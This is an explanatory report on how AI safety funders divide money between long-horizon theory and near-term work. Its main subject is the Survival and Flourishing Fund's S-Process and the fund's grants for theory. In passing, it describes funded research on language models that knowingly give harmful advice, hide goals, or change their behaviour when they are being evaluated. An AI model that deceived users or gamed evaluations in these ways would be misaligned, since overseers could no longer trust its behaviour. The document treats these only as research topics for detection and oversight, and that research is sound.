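# How philanthropic AI safety funders differ on long-horizon research

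## Short and long bets in AI safety, and who funds them

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidental failure, or the pursuit of aims its makers never intended. Some researchers work at AI companies. Others work at universities and nonprofits or on their own, and many of them depend on philanthropy from a fairly small number of foundations, funds and rich individuals.

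Philanthropic AI safety funders differ in how long they will wait for results. Some research deals with AI models that exist now and could make them safer within months. Other research is mathematics or philosophy that may need ten or twenty years before an engineer can use it, if anyone ever can. How a funder divides its money between the two depends partly on its AI timelines, meaning its beliefs about when transformative AI (AI that can transform society or match humans in every area) will arrive. It also depends on who makes the decisions, how long a grant runs, what the funder's mandate allows and where the money comes from.

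### Payoff horizon, grant duration and risk

The phrase "long-term research" conflates three properties of a grant. The payoff horizon is the time from funding a line of research to when its results could make AI systems safer. The grant duration is how long one grant pays for the work. The third property is how speculative the work is, meaning how likely it is to produce nothing useful.

Suppose a fund pays a mathematician's salary for one year to work on a general theory of agents. The grant duration is one year, but the payoff horizon could easily be twenty, so the mathematician will have to seek more funding many times before the theory is useful to anyone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds what in the field, gives $5,000 to $200,000 as the usual grant size at the Long-Term Future Fund, a small-grants fund that closed in August 2026. Grants of that size support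 one person for some months or a few years, however long the research takes.

Conversely, a long grant can fund work that is useful soon. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, wants new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behavior in language models, such as knowingly giving a user harmful advice. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers $300,000 to $1 million for such work, over one to three years. A team funded for three years could produce a detector in the first year that a company could run on its models in the second.

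That detector might also not work, so the project is speculative even though its payoff horizon is short. A foundation that pays for doctoral training, by contrast, can be fairly confident of getting trained researchers but will wait five years or more for their best work. Here, a long-horizon bet means a grant for work whose payoff is both many years away and uncertain.

A foundation with three-year grants can look patient yet turn down applicants whose work will not show results on a current model. A fund with one-year grants may support the same theorist for a decade through renewals, but the theorist bears the risk that a renewal will be refused.

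### What the research looks like

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agency and reasoning are. Its results should hold for any advanced AI, including systems built differently from today's neural networks. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a practitioner, places the work between mathematics and science, because agents are real things in the world but the methods for studying them are almost entirely mathematical, or arguably philosophical. One question in *My research agenda in agent foundations* is how to tell whether a machine learning system is, or contains, an agent. A chess program plainly steers toward an outcome, a thermostat does so only in a very thin sense, and a language model is hard to classify. Researchers in the area hope to prove which properties any safe system must have and which designs are impossible, and eventually to use those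 results to design systems that stay safe even when they modify themselves. Each step depends on the one before it, so the research has a long horizon.

Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on argument and theory to work out how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes it by how hard it is to evaluate, since neither experiments nor formal methods such as proofs can easily show whether a piece of it is right. One example is the question of whether an AI's values have to be exactly right. Some argue that they do, because people will eventually need AIs that they could trust with absolute power. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* rejects that version of the argument but accepts that success at alignment may need a lot of conceptual research. No test on a present-day model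 could settle the dispute. Agent foundations has some of the same trouble, since a mathematician can check a theorem about agents but has to argue that its definition of "agent" is the right one.

Near-term empirical work consists of experiments, evaluations and tools for AI models that exist now. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's research agendas, includes an example called "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers use lightweight tools, such as a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity), to build monitors for hidden goals and similar problems, and they can measure the effect right away. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, includes the question of when models change their behavior because they are being evaluated, and how tests can stay informative if they do. A researcher could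 start on that question this week by giving a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test.

How soon a kind of research becomes useful can change. According to the agent foundations agenda, a way of spotting agents inside machine learning systems could help with safety evaluations of real systems, which would make some of the work useful sooner. Progress in AI can also make theories testable. Amplified oversight methods let a weaker supervisor check a stronger system, for example by having two models debate each other in front of a judge. Most of the work on these methods has been theoretical, but Schmidt Sciences now considers models capable enough for meaningful experiments and wants to fund them. The early funders of that theory were making a long-horizon bet, and experimenters can now test the results.

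### Why timelines matter to a funder

Research that matures after transformative AI has arrived may be too late to influence how people build it. That gives a funder a rough sum to do. Call the payoff horizon *h*, the chance that the research succeeds *p*, and the worth of success *v*. If *T* is the number of years until transformative AI arrives, the expected value of the research is about

*p* × *v* × P(*T* > *h*),

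where the last term is the probability that transformative AI takes longer than the research does. Say a program in theory needs fifteen years. A funder who sees a 60% chance that transformative AI is more than fifteen years away will value the program three times as highly as one who puts the chance at 20%, even if the two agree completely about the quality of the research. For a project that pays off in a year, the same two funders would hardly differ.

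Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of agent foundations, has come to think that timelines are too short for the agenda to have a significant impact. Others in the field think this conclusion is premature, partly because foundational work can also help align the kind of systems that companies are already building. The calculation above is indeed too harsh in one respect. It treats the arrival of transformative AI as a sudden cutoff and leaves out the value of partial results along the way and of theory that remains useful during a slow transition.

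A funder can also make the opposite mistake of spending everything on the faults of current models. Schmidt Sciences judges that existing alignment methods improve a model's behavior in conditions that resemble its training but often fail in new or adversarial ones. Direct human supervision also becomes unreliable once a system outperforms its supervisors. If that is right, a funder could pay for many successful fixes, few of which would work on the systems that matter most. Some of the harder problems may also take too many years to solve in time if work starts only when they become urgent.

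AI may come to do much of the research, which complicates the choice. Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating the alignment research that experiments and formal methods can check, and suggests using a great deal of that work to help automate conceptual research safely. If AI systems can do twenty years of theory in two, paying humans to do it slowly now looks like a poor use of money. But someone will have to judge whether the machine-made theory is any good, and people who have spent years on such questions are best placed to do that. So a funder with short timelines could still have a reason to keep some theorists employed, though a weaker one than a funder who expects their theorems to arrive in time has.

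Opinion among funders has been moving toward shorter timelines. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the person who leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking in both areas reports that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before, potentially within the next few years. The author's own timelines have also shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI coding agents, revenue growth at the leading AI companies and personal experience of using AI every day. The author remains uncertain about these projections and thinks most of the funder's work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

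### The funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million that originated with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who has remained its main donor. It describes itself as a "virtual fund" that organizes applications and evaluations, after which donors decide where to give. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists the first round, at the end of 2019, at $2.01 million. The main round of 2026, in which Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor, came to $63.64 million, more than twice the upper end of the fund's estimate. Coefficient Giving committed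 over five times that amount in August 2026 alone.

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017. Its outgoing managers recall in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few others were making grants in AI safety at the time. The fund pooled donations and relied on part-time managers who spent most of their time on research or running organizations. Over its lifetime it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and started with roughly $0.9 million from the old fund's balance.

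Schmidt Sciences funds mostly academic research across several sciences. Its AI safety grants totaled about $10 million across 27 projects in 2025, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates $20 million for 2026. The main 2026 call has two tiers, one for proposals up to $1 million and one for proposals from $1 million to $5 million or more. Grants in both tiers last one to three years.

Industry money comes through the *AI Safety Fund* of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The fund dates from October 2023 and totals a little over $10 million. Contributors include the Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and philanthropic partners such as Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. The Forum is spending what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

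The Future of Life Institute works to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies through grants, policy work and public campaigns. Tallinn co-founded it, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile from the Cambridge research center LCFI. The Cooperative AI Foundation focuses on what happens when many AI systems interact. Its 2026 funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which Schmidt Sciences helps fund, offers grants of up to $1 million for one to two years.

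Several donors have only recently become large. Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that its giving on AI safety will rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 and formerly called Polaris Ventures, gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025, and the bulletin's guess for 2026 is $250 million. These figures are rough and may count some money twice, because funders also give to one another. Smaller newcomers include the Astralis Foundation, which expects to spend around $10 million jointly with Macroscopic through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis's call for work on how countries other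 than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, is a platform with no endowment. Donors can defer to evaluators they choose, and when two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving that round. Tallinn and Moskovitz both signed up for the first round. Together they also provide most of the money that Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund give out, so the field has fewer independent sources of money than funders.

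## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns evaluators' disagreement into grants

Jaan Tallinn supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, but other people choose most of the grants. Each year the fund recruits a group of evaluators, called recommenders, who estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. Each recommender then directs a share of the budget. The fund calls this the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because its software simulates many ways of dividing the money among the recommenders. A project that one recommender rates highly and the rest dismiss can still get a large grant, and so can research that most recommenders expect to mature too late.

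### From application to grant

The application form also serves as a request for a speculation grant, a fast early grant that one trusted person can approve. Getting one guarantees a place in the round. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules for 2026, a recommender can also add an application that lacks one, but more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Researchers who work alone, as many theorists do, must first find an organization to receive the money for them.

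The fund and its donors draw up a list of possible recommenders and invite some of them. Twelve people served in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Recommenders skim every eligible application and study some closely.

For each applicant, a recommender draws a marginal utility function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant already has. For a small theory group, a recommender might value the first $100,000 at 10 units of good per dollar, because that money keeps its two researchers employed, but value money beyond $300,000 at only 2 units per dollar, because the group has nobody else to hire. The units are arbitrary, so the curve is meaningful only in comparison with the same recommender's curves for other applicants.

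The recommenders then meet to argue about their evaluations. In announcing its second round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained that the recommenders pick the topics by approval voting, in which each person can back as many topics as they like. They revise their curves as they learn more, and the curves become final when the last meeting ends.

Tallinn also draws curves, one for each recommender, showing how much he values the next dollar that person directs. If a recommender's arguments impress him, he can raise their curve so that they direct more of the budget.

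The algorithm takes the recommenders in turn. Each time, it moves a small amount, say $1,000, from that recommender's share to the applicant whose next dollar the recommender values most. Because the curves slope downward, the recommender values each further dollar to an applicant less, and eventually the next $1,000 goes to a different applicant. The rounds continue until the shares run out. If Tallinn changes how much he trusts a recommender, the software can recalculate every grant.

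Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts or ignore them. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT before the round had finished, and the S-Process then recommended only $223,000 for it. The Future of Life Institute, a second funder in that round, drew on the same recommenders but made different grants. It gave about $1.5 million to four organizations and nothing to PIBBSS, a program that brings researchers from fields such as biology into AI safety, while Tallinn gave PIBBSS $186,000.

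### One champion against five skeptics

Suppose six recommenders direct $100,000 each. One values a theory project at 10 per dollar, and the other five value it at 0. All six value every other project at 5 per dollar. For simplicity, assume these values stay the same however much money a project receives.

If each recommender spends a separate share, the champion puts all $100,000 into the theory project and the skeptics spend their $500,000 elsewhere. If the fund averages the six opinions first, the theory project scores

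(10 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 ≈ 1.67.

That is well below 5, so the project gets none of the $600,000. It would match the other projects if three of the six evaluators championed it, or if a single champion valued it at 30. With four champions, it would receive the whole budget.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the S-Process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns readers not to take the results as the recommenders' average opinion.

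This isn't obviously the right way to spend money. A funder who thinks all six recommenders are equally likely to be right should expect a value of 1.67 per dollar from the theory project and 5 per dollar from the others, so the champion's $100,000 would be mostly wasted. The case for delegating depends on what the five zeros mean. In 2026 recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 applications, so a zero may mean a recommender never looked closely at the project. Theory is also hard for outsiders to judge, and the one person who follows a line of research may know something the other five don't.

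Recommenders' beliefs about timelines also affect their curves. Five recommenders who expect transformative AI within a few years may give a fifteen-year research program almost no value, while a sixth with longer timelines ranks it first. Averaging their valuations would probably leave the program with nothing. Delegating part of the budget to each recommender lets the program receive up to a sixth of the money, or more if the funder especially trusts the sixth recommender. The budget is then divided roughly as opinion is among the recommenders, which a funder unsure about timelines might want.

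Delegation also gives a champion less reason to exaggerate. In the example, a champion who claimed a value of 100 instead of 10 would still direct only $100,000, whereas under simple averaging they would direct the whole budget by claiming 31.

An evaluator who is alone in favoring a grant can be wrong, and the other evaluators can't veto the recommendation. They can only disendorse it publicly, which the fund marks with an asterisk. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received a $667,000 recommendation in 2025 despite two asterisks.

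### Tracks, the average and matching pledges

Since 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has divided its recommenders into three tracks. Six people serve on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Freedom here means that people can pursue their own goals without arbitrary interference from those in power. Fairness means that morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances. In *S-Process Tracks*, the fund worries that each value has come to look left-wing or right-wing, so a group seeking bipartisan agreement could neglect both. The separate tracks are meant to prevent this by giving each value recommenders who care about it.

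Recommenders on any track can fund any eligible applicant, and in 2025 they freely funded applications across tracks. The Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, although the fund had estimated $2 million to $4 million. This was close to the Main Track's $14.97 million, with half as many recommenders. Yet applications that targeted only freedom received $1.11 million from all recommenders combined. The fund cautioned that so much crossing over had made the distinctions between tracks less meaningful.

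Along with the human recommenders, the fund uses a simulated one called the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The software averages everyone's curves, weighting them so that each person has equal influence, and allocates a small part of each round's money according to that average. In 2025, that part was $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

In 2025 the fund began letting applicants choose to receive some or all of their money as matching pledges, which pay between $0.25 and $4 for each dollar raised from outside donors. With a $100,000 pledge at $2 per dollar raised, an organization collects the full amount by raising $50,000 elsewhere before its deadline. The algorithm rates applicants who opt in more favorably because the outside money will also do some good. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lists several aims, including attracting a wider range of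 donors and deferring somewhat to them on how much a grantee should get.

### What happened to theory groups in 2025

The recommendations for four applicants show how differently the tracks and the average can treat the same work. Much of agent foundations began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the four, though by 2025 MIRI was putting most of its effort into policy and public communication. ACS Research studies systems in which many agents interact. The Eisenstat Research Program is small and theoretical, and half of its grant passes through MIRI. Fairness Track recommenders recommended no funding for any of the four.

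| Applicant | Main Track | Freedom Track | Synthetic Mean | Total | Part that was a matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| ACS Research | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $706,000 | $306,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 | None |

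The first three look much like the theory project in the worked example. Together they received 23% of the Freedom Track's money, so at least one person on that track must have valued them highly. They received about 0.5% of the Main Track's money and none of the Synthetic Mean's. FAR AI, a nonprofit that does a lot of empirical safety research, received more from the Synthetic Mean ($676,000) than from the three tracks combined ($243,000).

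Theory research doesn't always depend on a single strong supporter. The Eisenstat program received substantial sums from both the Main and Freedom Tracks, and the average curve was high enough to add $147,000. Several smaller theory grants also drew on both tracks and the Synthetic Mean, including $258,000 to John Wentworth and $202,000 to James Payor, who each lead their own research. This may be because small groups ask for little, so even a mildly interested recommender may rate their first dollars highly.

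The zeros don't necessarily show disagreement, because an applicant's next dollar is worth less as money arrives from any recommender. MIRI's average curve might have justified a grant at first, then fallen too low once the Freedom Track recommenders had recommended $1.5 million. A later simulation gives this some support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) calculates where extra money would have gone under the same curves. With another $15 million, the algorithm would have recommended $160,000 more for MIRI, a tenth of what it already had. METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, would have received $1.21 million more, over twice its original $548,000. MIRI's supporters had apparently funded it nearly as far as they wanted to. The fund publishes totals by track but not the curves behind them, so outsiders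 can't separate this effect from disagreement.

Conflicts of interest also make MIRI's case harder to interpret. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, whom the launch announcement *Lightcone Commons* lists as its president, both served on the 2025 Main Track. Recommenders declare conflicts at the start of a round and can't direct money to organizations where they have a conflict, though they can answer questions about them. If the fund applied that rule as usual, only four Main Track recommenders could fund MIRI, and Bourgon and Soares, its most likely supporters, were not among them. The $46,000 is therefore weak evidence that the track's recommenders thought little of MIRI. PIBBSS and ACS Research make a clearer comparison.

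The same rule does less harm here than it would on a committee that needed a majority, because any other recommender can support the application. But it can't remove every conflict of interest. People who run organizations in a small field also evaluate their collaborators and rivals for funding, and they can influence colleagues in discussion.

The last column of the table matters most to the groups themselves. Setting aside speculation grants already awarded, MIRI's entire recommendation was a one-to-one matching pledge, so it had to raise $1,392,000 from other donors to collect all of it. PIBBSS had to raise $994,000 on the same terms. Opting in to matching had also improved both groups' evaluations, so their totals aren't strictly comparable with the Eisenstat program's. One enthusiastic recommender could secure a pledge for them, but collecting the money also required support from donors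 outside the round, which limits how much a pledge can help theoretical work with few other supporters.

### Different recommenders, different grants

The recommendations for some organizations changed greatly between 2024 and 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $54,000 for MIRI, $64,000 for ACS Research and $103,000 for the Eisenstat program, and doesn't list PIBBSS. The fund recommended far more for all four in 2025. Its recommendation for the Center for AI Safety fell from $1,146,000 to $289,000, although the center kept a larger speculation grant that had already been made.

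New recommenders probably explain part of this. The Main Track accounted for nearly all of the Center for AI Safety's money in 2024, and none of the people publicly named on that track served on it in both years. But new recommenders can't explain everything, because Nell Watson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz filled two of the three Freedom Track places in both years, and that track's recommendation for MIRI still rose from $54,000 to $1,561,000. The money the track directed had more than quadrupled, and matching pledges were new. MIRI's plans and need for money may also have changed.

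In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the 2026 recommenders argues that the fund chose several people who were predictably bad for the job. A funder can in theory ignore a bad recommender, but must notice the problem first. Even good recommenders may draw curves that don't match their views. One experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed after the critic objected. A fellow recommender, who may have drawn those curves, replied that the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the criticism overall. The critic also suspects that most recommenders didn't understand how matching pledges affected their results, and that several left the settings at their defaults.

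Recommenders are also short of time. The fund asks for about 30 hours, but the critic found that the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. Staff at the company that runs the process replied that recommenders could divide up the applications for deeper study and had to form opinions on only 50, and that the only other increase in workload was skimming about 80 extra proposals. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the specific criticisms and reports that the process was "clearly breaking down" under more than 200 applications. Mowshowitz, who has served four times, still views the process positively overall and thinks the participants do unusually well at not gaming it. Even the critic guesses that the grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

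Hurried evaluation is likely to disadvantage theory in particular. A recommender can check in a few minutes whether a team has built a useful test for current models, but could need days to work out whether a new definition of agency will lead to useful results. A recommender without that time may leave the curve near zero.

### A new decision every year

Grantees have to apply again for each round, and past support doesn't guarantee more. The total budget and each recommender's share of it aren't settled until the end, so even the recommenders have little idea how much an applicant will get. If a researcher planning ten years of work has an independent 80% chance of finding a supporter each year, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 11% (0.8^10). Savings and other funders can cover a gap, but a theorist without either may have to leave the field after one unsuccessful application.

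In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, the same critic compares this with an ordinary foundation, which can make one employee responsible for following a grantee over several years. That employee can explain what the foundation hopes to see and can promise future money if certain conditions are met. A temporary recommender can do little of this, because nobody knows whether they will return or how much money they will direct next time.

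Staff dispute the critic's claim that the fund has no institutional knowledge. Of the six to twelve recommenders each year, three to six are typically returning, and paid staff and a standing group of 30 to 40 people who approve speculation grants also retain knowledge. This should make support less erratic than the 80% example assumes, since a returning recommender who championed a group may well back it again. But the grantee still has no commitment to plan around.

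A reader of the comparison raised a further problem for fields that barely exist yet. A foundation can decide it wants a certain kind of research, look for people to do it and pay to build the institutions they need. Another reader cited the Rockefeller Foundation's role in creating molecular biology. Someone who joins the S-Process for three months before returning to another job can hardly do the same. The process is good at finding support for an unusual theory group that applies, but much weaker at creating one.

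### One funder behind many opinions

In 2024 and 2025, all the money in the S-Process came from Tallinn. The recommenders had different views, but their task was to judge charities by Tallinn's goals, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. Tallinn also decided how much to trust each recommender. Mowshowitz worries that this leads recommenders to say what Tallinn wants to hear and to back projects that will please him, perhaps even more than foundation staff do, since recommenders compete with one another for his trust.

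Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the software and now runs Lightcone Commons, sees the competition as a protection. Employees of a foundation share a reputation, so they have reason to present a united front to the donor and avoid exposing one another's mistakes. Recommenders with different worldviews have less reason to do so, and the funder hears their criticisms of each other's choices. Both effects could easily be present at once. A recommender might sincerely criticize a colleague's favorite project while choosing arguments that will appeal to Tallinn.

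The funder's own beliefs limit how much money long-horizon research can receive. If Tallinn became convinced that transformative AI was two years away, he could stop deferring to the recommenders who still valued theory, and they would have no money to direct, however strongly they favored it. On Lightcone Commons, which runs the same process with several funders, evaluators in that position could turn to another funder, unless the others had also shortened their timelines.

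## What the Survival and Flourishing Fund has paid for theory since 2022

Jaan Tallinn's stated priorities don't include agent foundations. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, he wants to restrict AI through measures such as data center certifications, speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. He also wants to support constructive work, including AI that assists human intelligence, safety specifications, and controls built into hardware. A theorist could contribute to safety specifications, but most of the other items are work for lawyers and engineers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets its recommenders fund applications outside these areas, and most of its theory grants depend on that rule.

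Tallinn said in 2025 that he also had no plan for spending by AI timeline, because his own timelines are uncertain. So he has neither set aside money for long-horizon research nor ruled it out. Funding for theory depends on what the recommenders champion each year.

The rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, together with the 2025 round, total about $146 million from the end of 2019 through 2025, most of it Tallinn's. In 2024 Tallinn also gave more than $16 million through the fund's Initiative Committee, which picks grantees without taking applications. The committee's largest grant was $4 million to Mila, a Montreal research institute. Only $400,000 of the committee's money went to a group counted as theory below, the Topos Institute, which works on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together.

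### Counting the theory grants

The fund describes almost every grant as "general support", so the counts here have to be based on what each recipient mainly does. The narrow count covers people and groups who mainly do mathematics or philosophy about agents, or about AI in general. The broad count adds groups that combine theory with experiments, bring theorists into the field, or build mathematical tools. Both leave out organizations with mixed programs, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk, and general training programs, such as AI Safety Camp.

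The table shows these rules applied to the last two rounds. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and the figures in parentheses show how much of each amount was a matching pledge.

| Recipient | Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | Narrow | 593 | 500 |
| John Wentworth | Narrow | 258 | Not listed |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | Narrow | 244 | 203 |
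| David Lorell | Narrow | 230 | Not listed |
| James Payor | Narrow | 202 | 207 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | Narrow | 140 | Not listed |
| Live Theory | Narrow | 128 (70) | Not listed |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | Narrow | 85 | 126 |
| Dovetail | Narrow | Not listed | 1,019 |
| Groundless Alignment | Narrow | Not listed | 16 |
| PIBBSS | Broad only | 1,014 (994) | 564 (482) |
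| ACS Research | Broad only | 706 (306) | 1,580 (228) |
| Missing Measures | Broad only | 338 | 276 |
| Timaeus | Broad only | 276 (206) | 829 (316) |
| Topos Institute | Broad only | 220 (20) | 643 (418) |
| Simplex | Broad only | Not listed | 647 |
| Iliad | Broad only | Not listed | 179 (159) |
| **Narrow total** | | **1,880 (70)** | **2,071** |
| **Broad total** | | **4,434 (1,596)** | **6,789 (1,603)** |

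The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025. The narrow count was 5.5% of that, and the broad count was 12.9%. Over a third of the broad total was conditional on outside donations, without which the groups would have received $2.8 million instead of $4.4 million. The narrow groups had much less at risk, because only Live Theory had a matching pledge.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Missing Measures is the least certain, and leaving it out would lower the broad share for 2025 to 11.9%.

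Including MIRI's $1.6 million from 2025 would make a much bigger difference, nearly doubling the narrow count to 10% of the round. The count excludes it, despite MIRI's history in agent foundations, because the grant was for general support and MIRI had announced in January 2024 that it was turning mainly to policy and public communication. Most of the money probably went to persuading governments and the public rather than to long-horizon research. In 2026 the fund lists no general support for MIRI, but MIRI is the charity that receives the Eisenstat program's $500,000, all of which belongs in the count.

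### From 2022 to 2024

Applying the same rules to earlier rounds gives the following shares. The totals for the second half of 2023 through 2025 are recommended amounts, which exclude speculation grants that exceeded a recommendation.

| Round | Total | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first half | $8.1M | $0 | $0.82M (10.2%) |
| 2022, second half | $10.0M | $0.17M (1.7%) | $0.82M (8.2%) |
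| 2023, first half | $21.0M | $0 | $0.07M (0.3%) |
| 2023, second half | $18.8M | $1.17M (6.2%) | $2.06M (11.0%) |
| 2024 | $19.0M | $0.29M (1.5%) | $0.99M (5.2%) |
| 2025 | $34.3M | $1.88M (5.5%) | $4.43M (12.9%) |
| 2026, main round | $63.6M | $2.07M (3.3%) | $6.79M (10.7%) |

Over the whole period, about 3% of the money went to theory on the narrow count and 9% on the broad one. Neither share rose or fell steadily.

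In 2022 the only grant in the narrow count was $170,000 for a project on "technical alignment impossibility proofs". The Topos Institute received just over $1 million across the two rounds, and ACS Research received $425,000. The table omits the Alignment Research Center, which received $2.18 million in the second half of the year. The center was known for theoretical work on extracting the information an AI system has learned, but it also housed the evaluations team that later became METR. Treating its whole grant as theory would raise the broad share for that round from 8% to 30%.

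The first round of 2023 went heavily to empirical work. The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team received $3.25 million, FAR AI $3.09 million in two grants, and Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models, $1.10 million. Together, the three received 35% of the round's funding. Topos, which received $69,000, was the only recipient in either theory count.

Theory received much more money in the second half of 2023, but it came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that Tallinn also largely funded, rather than the S-Process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) included $9.62 million from Lightspeed in its announcement for that round, and this accounted for all $1.17 million in the narrow count. The theory grants included $493,000 for Orthogonal, a group trying to specify an AI's goal in formal mathematics, $266,000 for James Payor, and $100,000 for a project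 titled "Jha Agent Foundations Research". Some of the smaller grants can be identified only by titles like that one, so the $1.17 million total is approximate. The S-Process recommended no money for any of these applicants, although Orthogonal had received a $275,000 speculation grant. The fund set its own amounts after Lightspeed's to avoid paying for the same work twice, so the lack of S-Process money doesn't show that its recommenders disliked theory.

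By 2024 the narrow count had fallen to $291,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $135,000 for a project called AGI Inherent Non-Safety, $103,000 for Eisenstat and $53,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. The institute had already received a speculation grant of $260,000, which it kept. Counting that grant instead of the $53,000 would raise the narrow share from 1.5% to about 2.5%, still less than half the 2025 share.

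### A second donor in 2026

The 2026 main round was 85% larger than the 2025 recommendations, but money for the narrow group grew by only 10%. Half of the group's 2026 money went to Dovetail, a small agent foundations group that wasn't on the 2025 list. CORAL, Wentworth and Lorell, who received a combined $628,000 in 2025, aren't on the 2026 list. They may not have applied, or may have found money elsewhere.

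The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists how much Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the round's new donor, are each giving to each organization. Moskovitz accounts for about $29 million, or 46% of the listed money. He accounts for 91% of the narrow theory money:

| Recipient, 2026 | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $65,000 | $435,000 |
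| James Payor | $9,000 | $198,000 |
| AFFINE | $37,000 | $166,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $44,000 | $82,000 |
| Groundless Alignment | $16,000 | $0 |

Tallinn's own contribution to the narrow group thus fell from $1.88 million in 2025 to $190,000 in 2026. By contrast, he provided about two thirds of the $4.7 million that went to the groups that appear only in the broad count.

Tallinn may have lost interest in agent foundations, or Moskovitz's money may have reached these small groups first, which would have made Tallinn's next dollar to them worth much less. The two donors may also have trusted different recommenders. The list doesn't show who recommended what, so readers can't use it to tell which explanation is right. Dovetail's amount is a round $1,000,000, so Moskovitz might even have set it by hand.

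The theorists face the same practical risk in each case. Most of the narrow group's 2026 money from this fund came from a donor in his first year with the fund, and the two largest grants made up nearly three quarters of that money.

### What the theorists work on

Alex Altair runs Dovetail and wrote the agenda described earlier on how to tell whether a machine learning system contains an agent. Other grantees work on how an AI forms concepts, how it should reason about a world too complicated to model, and how AI systems could come to trust one another.

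Wentworth and Lorell study when two minds that learn from the same world will form concepts that translate into each other. Suppose 2,000 flips of a biased coin are split into two halves. Either half is enough to estimate the coin's bias closely, and once the bias is known, neither half helps predict the other. They call a variable with both properties, like the bias, a natural latent. They have proved that if two agents make the same predictions about some data, and each agent's model contains a natural latent for that data, then each latent can be approximately calculated from the other. If human concepts are often natural latents, people might be able to find those concepts inside an AI built very differently from a brain. Whether they are is partly an empirical question, so a proof alone can't answer it.

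Vanessa Kosoy leads CORAL, which works on a problem in the standard theory of learning. An ideal Bayesian agent begins with a list of possible worlds and assumes that the true one is on it. A real agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it can't store a complete description of that world, and the usual guarantees may fail. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a whole set *H* of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

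max over π of [ min over μ in *H* of the expected value of π under μ ].

A hypothesis can then describe the part of the world that the agent understands and leave the rest open. Kosoy has since proved limits on how much such an agent loses while it learns. The proof covers a simple setting, in which the agent repeatedly picks among options with partly unknown payoffs, and is far from a guarantee about a language model.

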